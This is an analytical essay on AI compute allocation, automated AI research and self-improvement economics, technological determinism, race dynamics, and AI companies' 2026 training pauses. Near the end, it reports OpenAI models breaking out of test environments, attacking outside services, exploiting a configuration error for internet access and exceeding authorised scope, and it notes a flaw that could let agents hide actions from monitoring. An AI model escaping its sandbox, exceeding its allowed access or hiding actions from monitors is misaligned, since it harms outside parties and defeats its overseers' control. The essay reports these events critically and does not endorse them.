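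A laboratory that needs more chips to serve customers can take them from several kinds of research. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most R&D compute goes to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that are never released to the public. Cutting experiments may leave the next release on schedule but weaken the one after it, so the effect on the capability trend could appear a year or more later. However, a laboratory may be unable to reassign chips that a cloud partner uses to sell the laboratory's models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

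### What exists, what is on sale and what people use

Developers use models internally before they sell them, and they can withhold some capabilities or entire models from customers. OpenAI first gave Astra to selected organisations, planning to open it to paying users within days. Its launch page lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was still in its evaluation period in late October, four weeks after Google announced it. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

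When a company delays training a model, the capability itself arrives later, whereas a late release only delays outsiders' access to it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns.

A forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks by 2028 could be right about systems inside a laboratory but wrong about those on sale. Someone studying whether AI will speed up AI research needs to know when a laboratory will have such a system. An employer needs to know when it will be on sale, with which tools and at what price. Someone studying effects on the whole economy needs to know when many firms will be using it, which can be years later.

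Surveys from 2025 show how large that last gap was. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by The National, 88% of organisations reported using AI in at least one business function, but the use of AI agents stayed below 10% in almost every function. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, also cited by The National, found that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours by August 2025.

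Use has since grown quickly among big customers. According to The Indian Express, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much. Hindustan Times reports that about 250 organisations spend $10 million or more a year. But such customers are a small minority. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* cites an index by the company Ramp in which the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of model companies' enterprise revenue.

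Most other firms could use AI much more without a better model. They have yet to connect existing models to their own data, redesign their procedures and train their staff. The National compares this with electricity, which was available long before factories reorganised around electric motors. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models. Further price cuts would also make existing capabilities worth using for more tasks. Slower development of frontier models might also free chips for serving customers. If Anthropic moved a quarter of its research and internal compute to serving customers, the compute available for serving would rise by about 60%.

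None of this evidence comes from an actual slowdown, and there are reasons to expect that one would have some effect on adoption. Heavy users provide most of the revenue, and they may want better models the most. Developers also make cheap models partly by distilling expensive ones, so cheap models might improve more slowly if the best models stopped improving for several years.

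## Can AI systems make AI progress self-sustaining?

A laboratory needs years to recruit a thousand good researchers, but it can copy an AI researcher onto any available chip. Better methods also let the same chips run more copies. A laboratory could therefore run more AI researchers each time its methods improved, and use them to improve the methods again, without buying more chips. Progress would then be autonomous, with AI systems doing the research that improves AI. It would not necessarily speed up, because new ideas also get harder to find.

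### The condition for acceleration

With labour included, the ideas production function that Whitfill and colleagues use gives

growth rate of A ∝ (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ / A^β

where A is the level of methods, E is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on labour. Suppose AI can do everything a researcher does, so that L is the number of AI copies at work. If twice as efficient methods let the same chips run twice as many copies, L is proportional to A. With a constant stock of chips, this leaves

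growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^αλ, but the doubling also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. Progress therefore accelerates on fixed compute only if αλ is greater than β. This is less likely if research depends mainly on experiments (a low α) or if researchers working in parallel tend to duplicate one another's work (a low λ).

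With the earlier figures for OpenAI (0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β), αλ/β is about 0.64, and acceleration needs more than 1. The table shows how long methods would take to improve on fixed compute if β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

| αλ/β | Twice as efficient | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (extra AI labour adds nothing) | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years |
| 0.64 | 1 year | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |
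| 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 1 year | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

At 0.64, AI labour makes a large difference even though each doubling still takes longer than the last. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions usually slow such growth in finite systems long before that, but nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

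The estimate of 0.64 comes from a period when people did the research, so it may not apply to AI researchers. The calculation also counts only the extra copies that better methods make possible, and leaves out any increase in the copies' capability.

### More researchers or better ones

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to that simplification in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The simplification implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

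Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. His formula implies that an AI able to do half of all research tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, however many copies the laboratory ran. If the AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

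Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the supply of AI labour 1.07 times (95% interval: 0.45 to 2.52) and the ceiling set by capability 3.45 times (0.60 to 8.22). Acceleration requires both figures to be above 1, and it occurred in 49% of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency progress. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

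His model covers only the compute needed to run AI systems as researchers, not the chips needed for experiments and for training new models. The 49% therefore applies to a laboratory that never runs short of those chips, and a real laboratory's chances would be lower.

### Waiting for experiments

A thousand AI researchers who share enough chips for ten experiments may spend most of their time waiting. They could use that time to choose and design the experiments better, but at some point further thought would add little. The formula with a fixed α can't represent this limit, because in it doubling labour always raises research output by the same percentage.

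*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) replaces that assumption with a number, σ, for how easily labour can substitute for compute. If σ is exactly 1, the condition remains αλ > β. If σ is greater than 1, labour can stand in for compute and the condition relaxes to λ > β. With λ/β at 0.95, OpenAI would narrowly fail even that test. If σ is less than 1, experiments eventually limit progress, which can then accelerate only if new ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

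Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If the relative price of compute halves and a laboratory more than doubles its compute per employee, it is replacing labour with compute, which means σ is above 1. Using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58.

They then repeated the estimate using the number of experiments instead of raw compute. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the firm's models, since a test of a new idea may need to be nearly as large as the product it is meant to improve. The new estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

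The two results conflict because computation became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, salaries fell as a share of research spending. If the other input is measured as raw compute, laboratories bought more of it as its price fell, as they would if it could replace people. But models grew so quickly that the price of a single experiment near their scale rose faster than salaries. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

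The right estimate depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. A laboratory that can predict a large model's behaviour from tests on models a thousandth of its size can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, but AI researchers who kept improving at it could loosen the limit.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but could badly distort the second estimate if it changed over time. The first estimate is also fragile, because calculating the price of compute differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

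### What companies report about their own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed figures on automated research. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

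Anthropic used Claude to rate how much of the company's AI research and development is automated. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such ratings, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI's work.

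The share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how fast research moves. If Claude could do only 26% of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula implies that even unlimited copies would raise research output only about 2.2-fold. Anthropic judges its own gain to be smaller, saying in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (figure quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

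One reason is that people still have to check the code. Human review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code takes half of a project's time and reviewing it takes the other half, writing the code instantly would only double the project's speed.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, higher benchmark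 scores have not brought a matching improvement in actual research.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reviewed the evidence and found rapid gains in coding but less clear evidence on research taste. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. The experiment covered only one problem, and Anthropic ran it. Fist and Khan say the effect of automation on the overall speed of AI progress is "still unclear".

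The Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside measure, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, but Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5 suggests that its models are now improving faster than before. The index's steady trend is only limited evidence against a strong feedback loop, because AI assistance may have offset shrinking gains from other sources, and research that AI sped up during the summer may not reach a released model for months.

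### How much stronger the loop would have to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, uses such figures to propose a test for self-sustaining progress. If methods stay the same, raising a model's score on the Epoch index by one point takes roughly 15% more training compute. Better methods can replace that compute, and methods have historically improved about as fast as research effort has grown. So if a model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by more than 15%, researchers can produce the next point with its help, and progress accelerates without more chips or staff.

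To see how close Anthropic was to self-sustaining progress, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

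Even 9% is probably too high, because it is based on the staff's own estimates and because writing code is only part of research. Anthropic judged that its research was not yet moving twice as fast, which implies less than 4.5% per point over the same range.

But an average can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have contributed about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect later models to have contributed more than earlier ones. They cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

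Even if AI progress did cross the threshold, the acceleration might not last, because AI may be much better at some parts of research than at others. It may be especially good at the parts where a computer can check the result. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training then takes about half as much compute as before, but that amount can't fall much further unless the other step also improves. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI may improve rapidly at optimising software while its other abilities lag, in which case AI research could speed up without much effect on the wider economy.

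### The decisions left to people

A laboratory whose AI systems did all the research would still have to divide its chips between running those systems, running experiments and serving customers. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Somebody had to approve the compute for those agents, and managers could approve fewer of them or investors could decline to fund more.

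People would also choose the goals. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, as did about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs little compute. Still, a company could raise the share without making its AI less autonomous. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which people keep control of the direction while AI lets a company of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more.

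A third decision is whether to let AI do the research at all. A company or government could set rules on which models may do which research. Fist and Khan suggest limiting only the activities that pose severe risks and moving the chips and staff from those activities to safety research or to spreading AI through other industries. They argue that this need not slow innovation overall, even if it slows frontier AI.

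These choices give people less control if they can't follow the work they are approving. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic monitor checked all of them, and a second system sent only about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Faster progress would also leave less time to decide. If a new generation of models took six weeks instead of six months, two generations would pass between a board's quarterly meetings.

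### What limits on compute or staff would do

Below the threshold, handing research to AI makes progress depend more on compute. AI labour then grows with both the efficiency of methods and the number of chips, and the production function eventually gives

growth of A = (λ/β) / (1 − αλ/β) × growth of compute

With the OpenAI figures, the exponential rate at which methods improve would be about 2.6 times the rate at which compute grows. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve both the rate at which methods improve and the growth rate of time horizons. In a laboratory that relies on people, the growth rate of time horizons would fall slightly less, by 45%.

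Stopping compute growth altogether has a less predictable effect. If labour can't replace experiments, extra AI researchers achieve little, and methods take seven years to become eight times as efficient, as in the top row of the table. At 0.64, they take about four years. Above the threshold, progress accelerates despite a freeze, and governments or companies would have to remove chips or keep AI out of research to prevent it. If λ is 1, halving the number of chips would double all the times in the bottom row, which would slow the loop but not stop it.

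Limits on staff could matter more as automation advances, and then suddenly stop mattering. While AI can do most research tasks cheaply but not all of them, output depends on how many people are available to do the rest. In Tadepalli's model, halving the staff at that stage roughly halves output, because the laboratory already has more AI labour than it can use. If AI could also do the remaining tasks, the same cut would have almost no effect.

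## Is the course of AI fixed in advance, or do people direct it?

Even a laboratory run by AI systems would need people to pay for its chips, and those people could refuse. Their refusal might change little if someone else soon paid instead. The main dispute is about whether such a refusal would make much difference. Some people think the course of AI is fixed, some think people direct it, and others think developers could change it only by acting together.

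### The case for a fixed course

Technological determinism is the view that human choices hardly alter the course of technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this view to AI with few reservations in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and all three had worked at Epoch AI, according to Fortune. They know the data on AI trends well, but they also have a commercial interest in their conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company.

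Some argue that people will invent much the same things in much the same order, whatever they choose now. Physics and earlier inventions limit what people can build next. For example, nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Economic incentives push people to build whatever has become possible and useful.

Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and a bureaucracy that collected taxes, after more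 than 10,000 years of separate development. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

They expect the same forces to produce AI that replaces workers entirely. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Employers who fully replace their staff with AI would outcompete those who only give their staff better tools, so somebody will build the replacements. They think bans and regulations can delay this but not prevent it.

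### What simultaneous invention shows

When two people independently invent the same thing, neither was indispensable. If Hall had given up chemistry in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult invented the same process. But both men relied on the same science and new supplies of electricity, which other people had chosen to develop. AI companies likewise share published research, chip suppliers and sometimes investors. They therefore tend to reach the same results at about the same time, and a decision that affected what they share could delay them all.

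The GPT-4 example has this weakness. The compute was available by 2020 partly because customers had been buying more and more Nvidia chips. Barnett and colleagues take those purchases as given, even though they are among the human choices whose importance is in dispute.

A list of paired inventions also leaves out ideas that people were slow to develop or use. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. The entrepreneur Luke Drago adds in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, that people in Mexico before the Spanish conquest put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that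 people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

Determinists can explain such delays too. *human agency at stake*, a forum essay that partly defends Mechanize, cites the submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620. Nobody used submarines in combat for almost two centuries, because engineers still had no way to propel them and keep a crew alive for long. A delay fits the theory if some necessary condition was missing. But no date could count against the theory if determinists treat a quick invention as proof that the conditions were in place and a slow one as proof that they were not. Drago calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable for a similar reason. Its defenders could make it testable by naming the conditions and a maximum delay in advance. For instance, they could predict that someone will train a given kind of model within three years of its cost falling below $100 million. Barnett and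 colleagues set no such limit.

An invention that was bound to come can take more than one form. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the use of electric motors in household refrigerators to the electric power industry's influence over consumers. Gas-burning refrigerators would also have kept food cold. If OpenAI had not released a reasoning model, another company probably would have soon, but OpenAI's decision to choose reasoning over another very large pretraining run still shaped what customers could buy in 2025.

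Even when an outcome is certain, how it comes about can matter. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described "technodeterminist", compares AI with the end of the British Empire. Britain was going to lose the United States, Canada and India eventually. Canada gained its independence slowly and peacefully, while India's displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

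Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology. Their prediction would be correct whether the economy became fully automated in 2035 or in 2085, so their theory gives little help in forecasting how quickly AI capabilities will grow.

### Technologies that people slowed or abandoned

Grace argues that people often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers halted some early experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, then agreed at the Asilomar conference on rules for resuming them. Grace also cites nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and human genetic modification. Many countries have avoided the last two without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned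 a scientist who edited babies' genes.

Barnett and colleagues reply that these technologies did not offer what AI offers. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and governments built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. When a technology offered large, quick gains, restrictions failed. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years.

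This reply is persuasive against the idea that the world might give up advanced AI for good, because none of Grace's cases offered a company anything like Anthropic's recent revenue growth. The reply is less persuasive against long delays or limits on who may use a technology. Nuclear weapons support both sides. Governments built them, but eight decades later only nine countries have them, and Grace counts the limits on their spread as a success for coordination.

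The cases also suggest that restraint depends less on how valuable a technology is than on how quickly those who refrain fall behind those who don't. A vaccine might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives a year, but drug companies that obeyed the American ban didn't lose the American market, because the ban applied to their competitors too. A country that edited embryos would wait about twenty years for any economic benefit. An AI company that stops developing new models could lose customers within months, which makes AI harder to restrain than most of Grace's examples unless the same rule applies to all the main developers.

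### The case that people direct it

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI is not a single technology whose course could be fixed. The term covers many separate systems, including programs that predict protein shapes, translate text, recognise faces and generate conversation. John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, and Bender describes it as a marketing term that tied together the different problems they wanted to work on. She argues that companies still benefit from the label because people impressed by a chatbot come to trust other products sold as AI. AI start-ups received 64% of US start-up funding in the first half of 2025. Bender also objects to the claim that AI is an inevitable future that everyone must race towards, because this claim treats technology companies' goals as everybody's goals.

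The history of the field supports her point about money. Critical reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 led governments to cut their funding, and AI research entered the first of its "winters". A determinist would point out that researchers continued to work on translation, speech and images during the winters, often without calling it AI.

Bender also argues that chatbots create an illusion of thought and that sellers greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do. These claims are harder to accept after a year in which models learned to play unfamiliar games without instructions. But her argument about resources doesn't depend on them, because investors and governments can direct money towards a technology whether or not it works.

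Some writers who do not share Bender's doubts about the technology also argue that people direct its course. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), argue that people with economic and political power decide whether new machines mainly replace workers or make them more productive. Laws, taxes and trade unions can change those decisions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also reject determinism. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, as they did earlier technologies, which would give people time to shape how they use it.

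Drago's best example of people deliberately steering a technology is renewable energy. Wind and solar power could not at first compete with coal and oil, so governments and investors supported them until they could. He proposes doing the same for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. This would be demanding, since renewable energy needed sustained support before it was cheap enough to compete. Barnett and colleagues think AI that assists people could never compete in the long run with AI that replaces them, because the person using it would limit the output. Drago replies that the market for such tools is largest while ordinary people still have wages to spend. If full automation comes first, that market might never develop.

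Drago also lists choices that helped create today's AI industry. Google published its transformer research instead of keeping it secret. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT though most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes such choices brought human-level AI decades closer, but he doesn't show how long the same developments would otherwise have taken. The estimated delay of about four years without the transformer suggests a smaller effect, though a forecast that was off by four years would still have a large error.

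If people direct AI, some have far more influence than others. *human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that whoever owns the technology decides where to use it and who benefits. Drago thinks leading researchers also have unusual power, because companies struggle to replace them. He cites Meta's $1 billion offer to one researcher, which the company reportedly raised by $500 million after the researcher refused. Researchers' power would shrink if AI could do the same research.

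Past decisions also limit what people can still change. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, says that some future progress is "already locked in", because performance tends to follow investment and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities. Binding contracts like Anthropic's make compute supply easier to predict over the next few years, but they do not determine how much progress follows, because a company can still use its chips to serve customers instead of training new models.

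### Why one company's restraint may achieve little

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), explains how free choices can still lead to a narrow range of outcomes. Economic and military competition favours those who adopt the more advantageous technology, and those who decline to use it may go out of business, lose a war or eventually copy their rivals. Dafoe suggests that determinists and their critics can therefore both be right at different scales. People in a single laboratory make real decisions, but only some such decisions survive a century of competition.

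Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the same pressure among AI companies. While one company holds back, its rivals can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. She expects the pressure to increase as AI takes over research. A company that pauses for a month now falls about a month behind, but it would fall several months behind if its rivals had AI systems that could do several months of research in that time.

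Grace uses a simple game to show when it makes sense to race. Building the technology costs a player one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, but if anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster that costs both players ten units instead. With a 50% chance of disaster, a player can expect the following results:

| | The rival builds | The rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
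| **The player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **The player refrains** | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by matching the rival, since refraining is better if the rival refrains and building limits the loss if the rival builds. Two players who trust each other can therefore leave the technology alone, but two who don't will both build it, even though both would be better off if neither did.

The result depends on the chance of disaster. With Grace's payoffs, building alone is worthwhile if that chance is below 45%, and joining a rival who is already building is worthwhile if the chance is below 90%. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5–10%. At that level, both players would build, whatever each expected the other to do.

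Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented, and human extinction should presumably count for far more than ten units. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster, building alone would be worthwhile only when the risk was below about 8%. But the threshold for joining a rival who is already building would stay at 90%, because the player then faces the danger either way, assuming that a second builder doesn't add to it. Convincing a company that AI is dangerous might therefore stop it from starting a race but not from joining one.

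Caution can be the best strategy even in a competition. In a more detailed version of the game, Grace lets players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also protects the other. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing extinction and the rival puts no effort into safety. The player still does best by putting all their effort into safety, even though this removes any chance of finishing first. This result depends on the rival using the safety research.

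The safety rules of two leading AI companies suggest that their caution depends on their rivals. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI updated its framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

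These rules are good evidence that the companies want to be free to respond to competitors. They are weaker evidence that competition leaves them no choice, because a company that wants to continue anyway can use its rivals as an excuse. OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards but doesn't require them. OpenAI paused some of its training on its own initiative in 2026, and Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. So a single developer can stop for weeks and remain competitive. Neither company has tested whether it could do so for a year while its rivals continued.

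### What each view implies for forecasting and policy

A determinist has good reason to forecast by extending the trend. If companies are interchangeable, they don't need to know which one will make the next advance, or whether a particular manager will approve it. Someone who thinks people direct AI would instead model decisions such as how much investors will spend and how companies will divide their chips. Someone who emphasises competition would also model how developers react to each other.

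Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next and stops for a year. A forecaster who extends the trend would predict no delay, and one who models only the leader's decision would predict a year's delay. A forecaster who also models the competitors would expect the best available AI to arrive about three months late, because the second company would take the lead. If every company stopped for a year, the last two forecasters would both predict a year's delay. The forecasts therefore differ most when only one company stops.

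If the course of AI is fixed, governments should mainly adapt to it, for instance by retraining workers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Barnett and colleagues go further and argue for faster automation, because they expect it to bring abundance and medical cures. Their case for speed does not follow from determinism. *Water Above the Ocean* shares much of their determinism but warns that governments may treat citizens badly once they no longer need citizens' labour, and that moving faster leaves society less time to prepare.

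If people can direct AI, governments can steer it with subsidies, taxes and rules about its use. They could, for example, pay for research on tools that help nurses instead of replacing them, as they supported solar power before it was profitable. If competition is the main obstacle, governments should concentrate on rules that apply to all the major developers, but rivalry between states makes this harder. Grace argues that such rules do not always require a treaty, since countries with similar worries may adopt similar laws on their own, as many did with human cloning.

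Beliefs about what is inevitable can also influence which policies people consider. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one text each from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms AI does to marginalised communities. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments can halt its development. Andreessen expects technology and free markets to produce abundance if regulators stay out of the way. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless affected communities gain control over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as largely fixed unless society adopts their preferred remedy, and that this discourages people from considering other policies.

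Their study covers only three texts, and they acknowledge that they did not trace how such ideas reach lawmakers. They also use the word "determinism" too broadly. The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe unless governments stop it is a conditional forecast, in which human choices matter enormously.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's criticism of fixed rules is more useful. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶ operations of training compute as a threshold for regulation. They object that this assumes a model's danger depends on its compute. Even if it did at first, a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. If methods improve threefold a year, then two years later developers could match a model at the threshold with about a ninth of the compute. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capabilities.

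## How much would a deliberate slowdown delay capability?

### What companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about "pacing" AI, which means deliberately moderating how soon developers build systems above a given capability level. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for pacing. The Institute for Progress points out that this request could cover many policies.

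That same month, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

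In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the three steps he proposed: companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety.

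About a week later, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Reuters, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

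OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. By late November OpenAI had released new versions of its models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, so customers waited only weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

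Anthropic announced the longest of these delays on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) disclosed that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and that Anthropic will wait longer if its security is not good enough by January. No incident prompted the delay. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's claim that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. That claim is compatible with the delay, because a company can start one training run six weeks late and still improve its models faster than it did in 2025.

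### Why these pauses don't show up in yearly trends

The table shows the largest gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that the company could have missed because of each pause, assuming it made no progress during the pause and would otherwise have gained 15 points a year.

| Pause | Length | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning for release | 2 weeks | 0.6 points |
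| OpenAI, September: frontier reinforcement learning and internal use | 11 days | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic, from November: pretraining of the next model | at least 6 weeks | 1.7 points |

A single model's score is uncertain by about three points either way, so none of these losses would be visible. The real losses were probably smaller, because some research continued each time. The frontier trend also follows whichever company is ahead, so it keeps rising if Google sets a record while Anthropic waits.

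Amodei nevertheless called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long can erase much of a company's lead even though it barely affects the industry's yearly progress.

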